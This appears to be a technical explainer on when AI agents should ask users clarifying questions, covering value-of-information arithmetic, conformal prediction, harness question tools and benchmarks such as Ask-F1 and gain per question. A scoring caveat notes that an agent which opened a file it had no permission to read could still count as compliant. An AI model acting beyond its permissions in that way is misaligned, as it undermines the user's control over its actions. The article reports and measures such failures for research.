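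Suppose the agent considers the white and blue shirts equally likely, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the user wants a refund to their card rather than store credit. If the two are independent, its best guess at the whole call is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Learning the shirt color would raise that to 0.90, while learning the refund method would raise it only to 0.50. If a correct call is worth 1, the question about the shirt is worth 0.45 and the question about the refund 0.05. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, the agent should ask about the shirt and assume the refund goes to the card.

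The method separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions, and it penalizes repeat questions about the same aspect. Suri and colleagues built SAGE-Agent on this method. On ambiguous tasks, it achieved 7–39% higher coverage than strong alternatives, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions.

The calculation works best when a blank has a short list of possible values, like a set of orders or a choice of refund methods. It works less well when the blank is the text of an email, or when the user's goal is unclear and the agent does not yet know which tool to call. The probabilities also have to be estimated, and if the agent is wrongly 99% sure about the shirt, asking about it will look worthless.

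### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask. The user chooses the error rate, and the system, KnowNo, acts if the set contains only one option and asks otherwise.

In their example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is more than one bowl on the counter, one of them metal. The language model writes a few possible next steps and labels them with letters, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each letter. Ren and colleagues chose this format because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would make long and short plans hard to compare. KnowNo writes four steps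 and adds the fifth option. With three steps and the added option, the probabilities might be:

- plastic bowl, 0.48
- metal bowl, 0.31
- plate, 0.14
- an option not listed here, 0.07

To decide which of these are plausible, the method uses earlier situations where the right answer is known. Suppose the developers have 19 and record the probability the model gave the right option in each. If the user tolerates an error rate of 10%, the threshold for counting an option as plausible is the second-lowest of those 19 numbers. In a new situation of the same kind, the right option's probability is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 2 in 20.

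In general, for N earlier situations and a tolerated error rate ε, the developers subtract the probability of the right option from 1 in each situation and sort the results from smallest to largest. q̂ is the result in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂ stays in the set. If the lowest probability of the right option in the example is 0.12, the second-lowest 0.25 and the fourth-lowest 0.35, the robot behaves as follows.

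| Tolerated error rate | Threshold | Options that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | Plastic bowl | Puts it in the microwave |
| 10% | 0.25 | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Asks which bowl |
| 5% | 0.12 | Plastic bowl, metal bowl, plate | Asks, offering all three |

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because the threshold then drops, more options remain, and the robot asks more often. It requires that new situations be drawn independently from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and that the person always give the right answer. The basic version also assumes that each situation has exactly one right option, though Ren and colleagues extended it to several. Because any particular set of earlier situations may be unrepresentative, they used 400 situations and made the threshold stricter, so that the promised rate would hold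 for 99% of such sets.

The guaranteed error rate is an average over all tasks, so the robot can act on an uncertain option if it is right often enough elsewhere. In the first row of the table, it acts on an option to which the model gives a probability of only 48%. Every error also counts equally, whether the robot heats the wrong bowl of soup or sets fire to the microwave. A user who wants stricter limits on serious errors would have to set separate error rates for dangerous and harmless actions.

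For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. This keeps the guarantee valid for the complete task, even though each step changes what the robot sees next. In experiments with simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds its sets in the same way and fine-tunes the language model for use with them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) extends these methods to the tool calls of language-model agents and controls risk for separate groups, not only overall.

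General-purpose agents fit the assumptions less well than a robot in one kitchen does. Their users keep bringing new kinds of tasks, so a collection of earlier situations with known right answers goes out of date. KnowNo also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, and Matsnev points out that most commercial services do not provide them.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

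These methods all depend on a sign of doubt, whether a low score, a disagreement between programs or a second plausible option. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) examined what happens when that sign is misleading. In this study, a small model hands over to a stronger model instead of a person, but the decision has the same structure.

At the last step before answering, the small model should hand the task to the stronger model if its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and γ is a fifth of L, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the small model's real chance is 0.5 but its estimate is 0.85, it will keep the task, with an expected penalty of 0.5L. Handing over would have an expected penalty of 0.3L,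 made up of 0.2L for the handover and 0.1L for the stronger model's own errors.

Shaikh proved that the accuracy of the estimate limits how much extra loss such mistakes can cause, and concluded that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule. The estimate has to be learned from earlier runs with known outcomes, because a model can be wrong even when it assigns a high probability to every word it produces. In a first trial with two small coding models, two of the theory's three predictions held.

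### How the question reaches the user

Once an agent has a question, the harness has to deliver it to a person and return the answer. Pu and colleagues gave their agents a tool called ask_user for this, and Claude Code has AskUserQuestion for the same purpose. A dedicated tool lets the harness recognise a question, pause the run, and pass the reply back like any other tool result. If the agent instead writes its question at the end of an ordinary message, the harness may treat the run as finished, and the question may go unread until much later if the job is unattended.

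For a long pause, the harness has to save the agent's state, as Claude Code can. Saving the conversation is easier than accounting for circumstances that may have changed by the time the answer arrives. If the user takes three days to choose between the shirts, the agent has to check again that the shop still accepts the return. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can also fork a session, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*. They can settle the open questions once, then start the work in a separate copy that contains the answers.

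Codex also has a plan mode, in which the agent gathers context, identifies ambiguities and proposes a plan before it writes any code. By reading the plan, the user can catch assumptions that the agent did not recognise. If the plan for the sales report includes "total revenue by calendar quarter", a user who wanted fiscal quarters can object, even though the agent would not have asked. Fang and colleagues made CONTRA into a Claude Code plugin with a similar purpose. It reports the decisions in a piece of programming work that the user should confirm.

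Reviewing a plan takes longer than answering one question, and it catches only the gaps visible at the start, so an agent still needs a way to ask questions after its plan is approved. When Edwards and Schuster used their pair of agents with Claude, about 42% of the questions came early in the run and about 43% in the middle, according to the blog.

An agent can also post a question, continue with work that does not depend on the answer, and use the reply when it arrives. The results of Wang and colleagues, in which an agent could search while its question waited, show why this can save time. But the harness must then be able to deliver a message to an agent that is already busy, and the agent must keep track of which steps depend on the missing fact, or it will reach one of them and guess.

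The agent can offer a list of options or ask an open question. A list is quicker to answer and shows the user how the agent has understood the problem. But the right answer may be missing from the list, and the user may then pick the nearest option. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by including "an option not listed here" among the choices from the start. If that option is right, the user describes the correct action. An open question avoids steering the user, but it takes more work to answer, and the agent then has to interpret a reply that may also be ambiguous.

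### Alternatives to stopping for an answer

An agent can act on a guess and tell the user what it assumed. For the sales report, it might write at the top that it used calendar quarters. In the earlier example, asking took 5 minutes of the user's time and a silent guess wasted 12 on average. Suppose the note takes a minute to read, and a user who spots the wrong quarters straight away loses 15 minutes instead of 60. The expected time lost is then 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 minutes, slightly less than asking. But if the user overlooks a wrong assumption half the time, a wrong guess wastes 37.5 minutes on average, and the expected time lost rises to 1 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 8.5 minutes, which is worse than asking. The agent should therefore state its assumption where the user will see it before relying on the work, not at the end of a long summary.

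The agent can also start with a step it can undo. If the instruction is to delete "the old branch" of a code project and several branches fit, it can archive the likeliest one and say so. This protects against a wrong guess only if somebody notices the mistake while the archived copy still exists. Some actions have no reversible version. A sent email can't be taken back, and restarting a live service interrupts its users even if the agent does it correctly.

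An agent can also prepare the work and leave the final step to the user, for example by saving an email as a draft or listing the files that a command would delete. This is useful if it shows the user which choice is still open. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on maintaining software systems and found that they often stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out. The paper counted these separately from questions. If the agent doesn't say what it needs to know, the user has an unfinished task and no question to answer, and must work out why the agent stopped.

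### The same model in different harnesses

Ji and colleagues ran some models in more than one harness, using 69 kinds of task and 32 wordings of each, from complete to very vague. They let the agents act without asking a person to confirm each action. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an independent harness.

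| Outcome with Codex-5.1-mini | In Codex | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Asked a question | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Stopped with an analysis, plan or dry run | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Refused | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Ji and colleagues say the model's stops turn into dry runs in OpenCode. That accounts for about 7 of the 21 points of difference, but a larger part, about 9 points, comes from runs in which the model went ahead and acted. A harness that discourages questions can therefore make the model guess more and make its stops less useful.

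Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether the harness has an explicit tool for asking the user. They did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode or removing it from Codex, and the harnesses also differ in their prompts and in how they manage context. The effect was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode. Changing the model made a much larger difference, since DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs in OpenCode. They conclude that the tendency to ask comes mainly from the model, and that the harness affects whether that tendency appears.

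*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a more complete comparison by running each of five models in each of four harnesses. It used 48 tasks, each in seven versions, one complete and six underspecified, and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in an average of 26.6% of runs on the underspecified versions. The averages for Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

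The asking rate varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9 points), but almost all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw. The averages for the other three harnesses were within about two points of each other.

Codex is in the low group in this study, but in the other study Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often when it ran in Codex. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but together they give reason to doubt that Codex generally makes models ask. Huang and colleagues compared whole harnesses rather than changing one feature at a time, so their results can't identify why agents in NullClaw asked more. They also never answered the agents' questions, so they had to estimate the benefit of asking from runs with full information.

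## How is asking scored against outcomes?

A test that checks only the finished work gives the same mark to an agent that guessed correctly and one that asked. An agent that picks one of the two shirts at random has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, although it never finds out which shirt the user meant. An agent can also ask the right question, get the answer, and still fail because of an unrelated bug. Researchers therefore score the questions as well as the result, which requires knowing in advance what information each task lacks.

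### Building a task with a known gap

Trinh and colleagues created tasks with known gaps, starting from software repairs and database queries on which the best models had a pass@3 of about 85%. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks and recorded the answers for the simulated user to give in a registry that the agent cannot see.

Each task then had to pass two checks. The necessity check requires that a set of reference models pass no more than 5% of the time when they have no way to ask. If they do better, the answers can be guessed or worked out. The sufficiency check requires that at least one model come close to a 90% pass rate when given all the answers (Trinh and colleagues give the bar as 85% on the benchmark's website). If no model does, something other than the gaps is making the task hard.

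Guessing fails only if there are many possible answers. With 50 equally likely values, three random guesses succeed about 6% of the time. The annotators' rules therefore exclude defaults that an experienced developer would guess, such as three retries or port 8080. Closing one gap must not reveal the answer to another, and nothing the agent can read may contain an answer. The agent discovers most of the gaps only while working, so when Claude Opus 4.6 had the text of the database tasks but could not inspect the databases, the share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%.

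Only one model has to pass the sufficiency check, so another model might ask about everything and still fail for lack of skill. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 67.3% of the software tasks when given full information. It is therefore fair to compare each agent with its own full-information runs.

Pu and colleagues automated most of this process. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and for guessability (whether an agent could recover the value by itself). A piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of a required output file, which nobody could guess, gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent might find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5, so it gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

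These ratings are only predictions, so the researchers also ran agents several times on each altered task and sorted the tasks by the results. To compare the runs, they looked at which of the task's checkpoints each run had passed at the end.

| Class | What happened in the trials | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | The agent needs the missing fact |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded, and the end states differed | The agent is guessing, sometimes correctly |
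| Benign | Every attempt reached the same successful end state | The agent can infer the missing fact |
| New task | Every attempt failed in the same way | The altered instructions describe a different, complete task |

Removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear but different task, which is to find all users. A language-model judge identifies these new tasks. Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The researchers discarded the new tasks but kept some benign ones, which are useful because a good agent should be able to do them without asking.

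The classes depend on the agents tested as well as the tasks. On the 31 software tasks in the outcome-critical class, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@3 of 45%. A newer model may infer details that an older one had to ask about, making the question unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues store the removed facts as a user knowledge set, a list of questions with their answers. In one entry, the question is whether to attach the workout plan or the workout motivation note to an email, and the answer is the motivation note. If the agent's question matches an entry, the simulated user gives only that answer. Otherwise, it tells the agent to decide for itself. Some tasks list questions that the agent should not ask. For example, if the agent seeks approval for a coffee maker that already meets the user's conditions, the simulated user replies that the agent didn't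 have to ask.

The researchers confirmed that each task was solvable by writing a program that completes it using the scripted answers, and they checked that the program needed every fact in the set. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when its prompt included all the facts, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything. On tasks where the only problem was an underspecified goal, it completed 24.5% without answers, by guessing. The benchmark's main score gives no credit for guessing, because a task counts as passed only if the agent completed it and asked every required question.

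### Counting runs, questions and gaps

The simplest measure is the ask rate:

ask rate = runs with at least one question / all runs

Measures of asking depend on what counts as a question. Pu and colleagues count calls to a dedicated tool. Huang and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and mark any explicit request for information or permission, including requests in ordinary messages. They themselves then audited the labels.

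A high ask rate on underspecified tasks can be good or bad, because it doesn't account for unnecessary questions on complete tasks. An agent that asks on all of 50 underspecified tasks and all of 50 complete ones has a 100% ask rate on the underspecified tasks, but it correctly decides whether to ask only half the time. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask for clarification, reports both ask rate and decision accuracy. Its trained agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly on 83.95% of vague and complete instructions combined. Other methods with similar ask rates differed substantially in accuracy.

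The F1 score that Matsnev used also covers both underspecified and fully specified tasks. It combines precision (of the runs in which the agent asked, the share where the task was underspecified) with recall (of the runs with underspecified tasks, the share where the agent asked). But an agent that asks about an underspecified task counts as correct even if its question is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues count individual questions and gaps instead:

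question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

gap recall = gaps resolved by asking / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the researchers' example, a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, so recall is 80%. If one relevant question resolved each gap, precision is 4/50 = 8%, and Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The researchers chose the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower figure, so an agent could not get a good score by asking about everything. They point out that using an agent that asks 50 questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

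The example works only if the other 46 questions are irrelevant. The published formula still counts a question as relevant if it asks about a gap the agent has already resolved. If all 46 were rewordings of the four good questions, precision would be 100% and Ask-F1 would be 88.9%, with the same 50 interruptions. The researchers' training reward, which is based on Ask-F1, does penalise repeats.

The score also depends on the language model that judges which questions are relevant. Compared with human labels, this judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it rejected about 9% of valid questions. A wrongly rejected question lowers the agent's precision, and also lowers its recall unless the agent rephrases the question and tries again. The researchers say they aimed for higher precision in the judge because rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark, but that is a reason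 to aim for higher recall.

### Measuring what the answers were worth

None of these formulas includes the result of the task. Pu and colleagues connect the two by dividing the improvement in success by the number of questions:

gain per question = (success when the agent can ask − success when it cannot) / questions asked

On the short tool-use tasks of MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and its pass@3 rose by 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but at 0.07 points per question, which implies well over 400 questions. When two agents gain the same amount, the one that asked fewer questions has the higher gain per question. These scores cannot be compared across benchmarks, because the gain is an average over tasks while the number of questions is a total. Doubling the number of tasks would halve the score of an agent that behaved the same way.

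Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered so that the results would not depend on how a particular simulated user replies. For each run that contained a question, the researchers replaced the outcome with the average of three full-information runs of the same task, model and harness:

estimated outcome = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the share of the matching full-information runs that succeeded. The estimated gain from asking is the estimated outcome minus J, averaged over runs.

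Suppose an agent attempts a task three times, and F is 2/3. In the first run, it guesses without asking and fails. In the second, it asks and stops. In the third, it asks, carries on without a reply, and happens to succeed. The observed outcomes are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. The estimated outcomes are 0, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.44, so the estimated gain is 0.11. The third run's score drops from 1 to 0.67 because the formula replaces successes as well as failures.

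The estimate assumes that the user supplies all the missing information, whatever the agent asked, so an agent that asks about the font also learns the goal. It also assumes that the agent then performs as if it had known everything from the start, which leaves out any damage it did before asking. If an agent opened a file it had no permission to read and then asked a question, its run can still count as compliant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

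### Asking as a form of abstention

The problem resembles an older one in machine learning, in which a classifier may abstain. A program that reads X-rays might decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If it decides 60 of 100 images and gets 3 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate is 5%. With a lower confidence threshold, it might decide 90 and get 18 wrong, raising coverage to 90% and the error rate to 20%. Plotting error rate against coverage at every threshold gives a curve, and a better program has a lower error rate at the same coverage.

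Coverage is the share of tasks on which an agent goes ahead without asking, so its ask rate is 1 minus its coverage. An agent that makes few mistakes on the tasks it covers may have good judgement, or it may ask more often than other agents. Telling these apart would require a test that varies how readily the agent asks. The precision and recall that Matsnev reports depend on an adjustable threshold, but most agents have no such setting.

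An instruction can serve the same purpose. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed, in others that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, and in the rest neither. The gain is in the average checkpoint score, which gives credit for partly finished work.

| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain (points) | Gain per question |
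|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 |

The benefit of each extra question fell faster than the averages show. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per extra question, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question. Whether those last 80 questions were worthwhile depends on the value of the user's time, which the researchers say they did not quantify.

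The comparison with classifiers is limited because a classifier is done once it abstains, while an agent has to ask about the right thing, understand the answer and finish the work. A task can also have several gaps in its instructions, and an agent may ask about one and guess another.

### Three agents on one task

In another version of the quarterly sales report example, the request leaves four choices open: whether to use calendar or fiscal quarters, subtract returns, include online sales, and show figures in dollars or thousands of dollars. Each choice has two equally likely answers. A mistake on any of the first three takes an hour to fix, while changing the units takes two minutes.

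Three agents attempt the report, and each would always get it right with full information. The silent agent guesses on all four gaps. The selective agent asks about the first three, then shows the figures in thousands and says so in a note at the top. The third agent asks 20 questions, of which four resolve the gaps and 16 are irrelevant. As before, each question takes the user five minutes, and the note takes one minute to read. In the table, success means all four choices match what the user wanted.

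| Measure | Silent | Selective | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Question precision | undefined | 100% | 20% |
| Gap recall | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Ask-F1 | 0% | 86% | 33% |
| Success | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| Success, if all required questions must also be asked | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gain per question (points) | undefined | 14.6 | 4.7 |
| Success estimated from full-information runs | 6% | 100% | 100% |
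| User's time, including rework | 53.5 min | 17 min | 100 min |

The constant agent does best on recall and success, while the selective agent does best on precision, Ask-F1, gain per question and the user's time. Even the silent agent does better than the constant agent on the user's time, if somebody notices the silent agent's mistakes. The ask rate and the estimate from full-information runs can't distinguish the selective agent from the constant one. The estimate also credits the selective agent with using the right units, though it never asked about them.

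The selective agent's success rate is 50% only because the test checks the units. If the test ignored them, the selective agent would succeed every time, like the constant agent. The ranking therefore depends on whether the test's designer counts a two-minute correction as a failure.

The scores also depend on whether the agent combines its questions. Suppose the selective agent puts all three questions into one message. Trinh and colleagues match a question to at most one gap, so the agent would get one answer, and its Ask-F1 would fall from 86% to 40%. Pu and colleagues instruct their simulated user on MCP-Atlas to answer every part it can. If it did, and the message counted as one question, the gain per question would triple to 43.8 points. A real user would probably prefer one message to three interruptions.

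### Gaps and questions of unequal weight

Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight. An agent that asks about the units but guesses the quarters scores the same as one that does the reverse, although a wrong guess about the quarters means an hour of rework and a wrong guess about the units means two minutes. Trinh and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting only gaps that would leave the work wrong or unusable. Equal weights are therefore more reasonable inside their benchmark, but two such gaps can still differ greatly in the harm they would do outside it.

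Some evidence suggests that certain kinds of missing information reduce success more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from descriptions of software faults. Across 700 altered descriptions, success fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated each kind's contribution using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the factors behind it. Details of the error itself averaged 0.183, compared with 0.057 for the expected behaviour and 0.036 for outside references. The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking is tentative, but it doesn't support treating all gaps alike.

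Ask-F1 also gives no credit for a safe assumption that the agent declares. The selective agent loses a quarter of its recall for deciding the units itself, even though asking would have taken five minutes and saved an expected one minute. Safe assumptions are common in ordinary work, but there should be few in Trinh and colleagues' tasks, because their rules exclude gaps with an obvious default. An agent tuned to maximise Ask-F1 on a list that included minor gaps would ask about things it should decide itself.

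Precision also weights all questions equally, whether an irrelevant question takes the user two seconds or ten minutes, and whatever the reason it was irrelevant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate redundant questions, which the instructions already answer, from unanswerable ones, such as asking a typical user about the internal state of a cache manager. An agent that asks redundant questions needs to read more carefully, while one that asks unanswerable questions needs a better idea of what the user knows.

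As in the comparison by Fang and colleagues, a sensible question can be missing from the list, so Chen and colleagues base their main score on recall. Their tasks often have several valid solutions, and nobody could list every reasonable question in advance, so precision might penalise agents for good questions. Even on tasks that agents completed, only 80% to 91% of their questions were on the list. But recall alone does not penalise the constant agent's 16 irrelevant questions. Chen and colleagues report precision separately, so readers can see both problems.

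### Why rare askers can look efficient

An agent can raise its average gain per question by asking only where the benefit is largest. Suppose asking one question per task would raise the chance of success by 80 percentage points on one task and by 40 on each of nine others. An agent that asks only on the first task gains 80 points per question. An agent that asks on all ten gains only 44 points per question, but its total gain is 440 points rather than 80. The user is better off with the second agent unless answering questions is very burdensome.

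Something similar happened on the simulated office tasks in TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points of pass@3, or 0.24 points per question, the highest per-question gain in the study by Pu and colleagues. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained 6.5 points, or 0.04 per question. Pu and colleagues conclude that selective askers tend to gain more from each question. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the extra questions were a mistake.

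Chance also has a large effect when there are so few questions. The gain is the difference between two separate sets of runs, which can differ even if the agent asks nothing. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, but its average checkpoint score was 7 points higher when the question tool was available. A 4.8-point gain elsewhere could easily be noise, but it looks impressive when divided by only about 20 questions.

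### A link between asking and success that is built in

Trinh and colleagues argue that the quality of an agent's questions determines whether it completes the task. This is largely true by design in their benchmark, because they built it so that an agent must resolve every gap to pass a task, with a small allowance for luck in the check that each gap is necessary. A moderate weakness in asking therefore produces a very low success rate. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four only 13% of the time. At 80% per gap the figure is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%.

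This design is reasonable because if agents could succeed by luck, success would say little about their judgement, and gaps they could work around would make the comparison less clear. The strong link between recall and success confirms that the test works as intended, but it doesn't show that failing to ask does as much harm in ordinary tasks, where an agent can often infer a missing detail or get it wrong without consequence.

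Precision has no such link to success, because an agent that asks an irrelevant question just gets the reply "irrelevant question" and carries on. This helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 both had a pass@3 of about 20%, even though Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%. On the benchmark's website, Trinh and colleagues attribute this to GLM asking fewer questions and making better use of the answers.

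The published figures suggest that GLM asked more questions than Gemini, not fewer. GLM resolved 42% of the gaps with a precision of 23%. Assuming an average of 3.8 gaps per task and one relevant question per resolved gap, it asked about seven questions per task. The same calculation for Gemini, which had 48% recall and 39% precision, gives between four and five, which agrees with the published counts. The two agents had similar recall, which affects success, but very different precision, which affects only the user's patience.

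## How well do current agents ask?

In April 2026, the best agents solved about 39% of database tasks and 9% of software tasks when they had to notice missing information and ask for it, although they could solve most of these tasks with full information. By December, the top scores on the same benchmark were close to 80%. But in a planning test published in November, frontier models uncovered at most about half of the missing facts that mattered.

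### Software and database tasks in early 2026

Trinh and colleagues tested four models in SWE-agent, a harness for coding tasks. The models attempted 300 tasks, containing 1,131 gaps, under three conditions: with no way to ask, with a tool for asking, and with full information. They solved almost none of the tasks when they had no way to ask. The table shows pass@3 for the other two conditions and how the models used the tool.

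| Tasks and model | Full information | With ask tool | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
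| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |

The two GPT models asked too few questions. Database tasks had four gaps on average, so an agent that asked one question could not have closed them all. Gemini asked more than enough questions on the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of them were irrelevant. Claude asked about equally often on database and software tasks, but its questions were half as likely to be relevant on the software tasks.

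No model resolved more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern without detecting it. A database question that depends on a company's own definition of "overcrowded" is easier to recognise as incomplete.

Agents also have to inspect their environment before they can detect most of the gaps. In the test described earlier, Claude's recall fell to 11% when it could not inspect the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the instructions.

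The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong. Acting on false beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures on database tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience" even though it had information stating that the column did not exist in the production database. Having a tool for asking made little difference to this pattern, since an agent that is sure of something false has no reason to ask about it.

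When Gemini had no one to ask on database tasks, it had 50 tool-use failures, and in 28 of them it never made the crucial tool call. With the ask tool, it had 17 tool-use failures. It never made the crucial call in three of them, and most of the other 14 came from calls with wrong parameters.

Claude explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, and sometimes stated that a task was impossible before submitting an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty but doesn't act on it. Their main evidence is that Claude detected it was stuck in 45% of one category of failures, but that is only nine of 20 runs, and Claude had no way to ask in that condition. With the ask tool, the count was eight of 20 (40%) for Claude, 12 of 34 (35%) for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 (31%) for Gemini, so the evidence that this trait is specific to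 Claude is weak.

The paper's extended results give reason to doubt its description of such patterns as stable traits of each model family. GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps across both domains, more than any of the other nine models listed and about twice as many as GPT-5.4. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 resolved 55%, while no other model exceeded 36%.

### The effect of harnesses and instructions

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test in harnesses that people use for everyday work. With default settings, the agents rarely asked. Pass@3 was 7% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The researchers say that some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation.

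They then gave the agents a custom tool for asking and tried different instructions on when to use it. Codex did best when told that it must ask and would fail the task otherwise. It asked 4.7 questions on average, up from 0.5, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. Much of its low original score therefore came from asking too rarely, which its user could have changed with a few sentences of instruction.

The same instructions added only 0.9 questions per task in Claude Code, where pass@3 reached 12%. Claude responded better when the instructions no longer let it skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer. The best result with Claude Code was 15%. All the agents still did much worse than with full information.

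These instructions suit the benchmark better than they would suit ordinary work. The code in these tasks never contains the missing information, so an agent loses nothing by refusing to infer it. In ordinary projects the code often does contain it, so an agent following the same instructions would ask its user about things it could have looked up. Every task was also underspecified, so the experiment could not measure how often agents with the new instructions would ask questions on fully specified tasks.

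### Scores of newer models

Trinh and colleagues maintain a leaderboard that ranks agents by pass@3 when they can ask. These are some of the scores as of 5 December 2026, all from SWE-agent.

| Model | pass@3 |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.3% |
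| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The margins of error are between four and six points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a combined pass@3 of 24%. Newer models have not always scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7's 41.7%, though both differences could be due to chance.

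Even so, the improvement since spring is far too large to be noise. Because passing requires getting nearly all the missing information, the newest models must be asking about much more of it. It is less clear how much of this would carry over to other work, because two thirds of the tasks are public and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. SWE-agent's prompt also tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it cannot resolve something from its environment.

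Pass@3 is also a generous measure. An agent that succeeded on only 39% of independent attempts would reach 77%, even if it asked its user far too many questions.

### Which agents over-ask and which under-ask?

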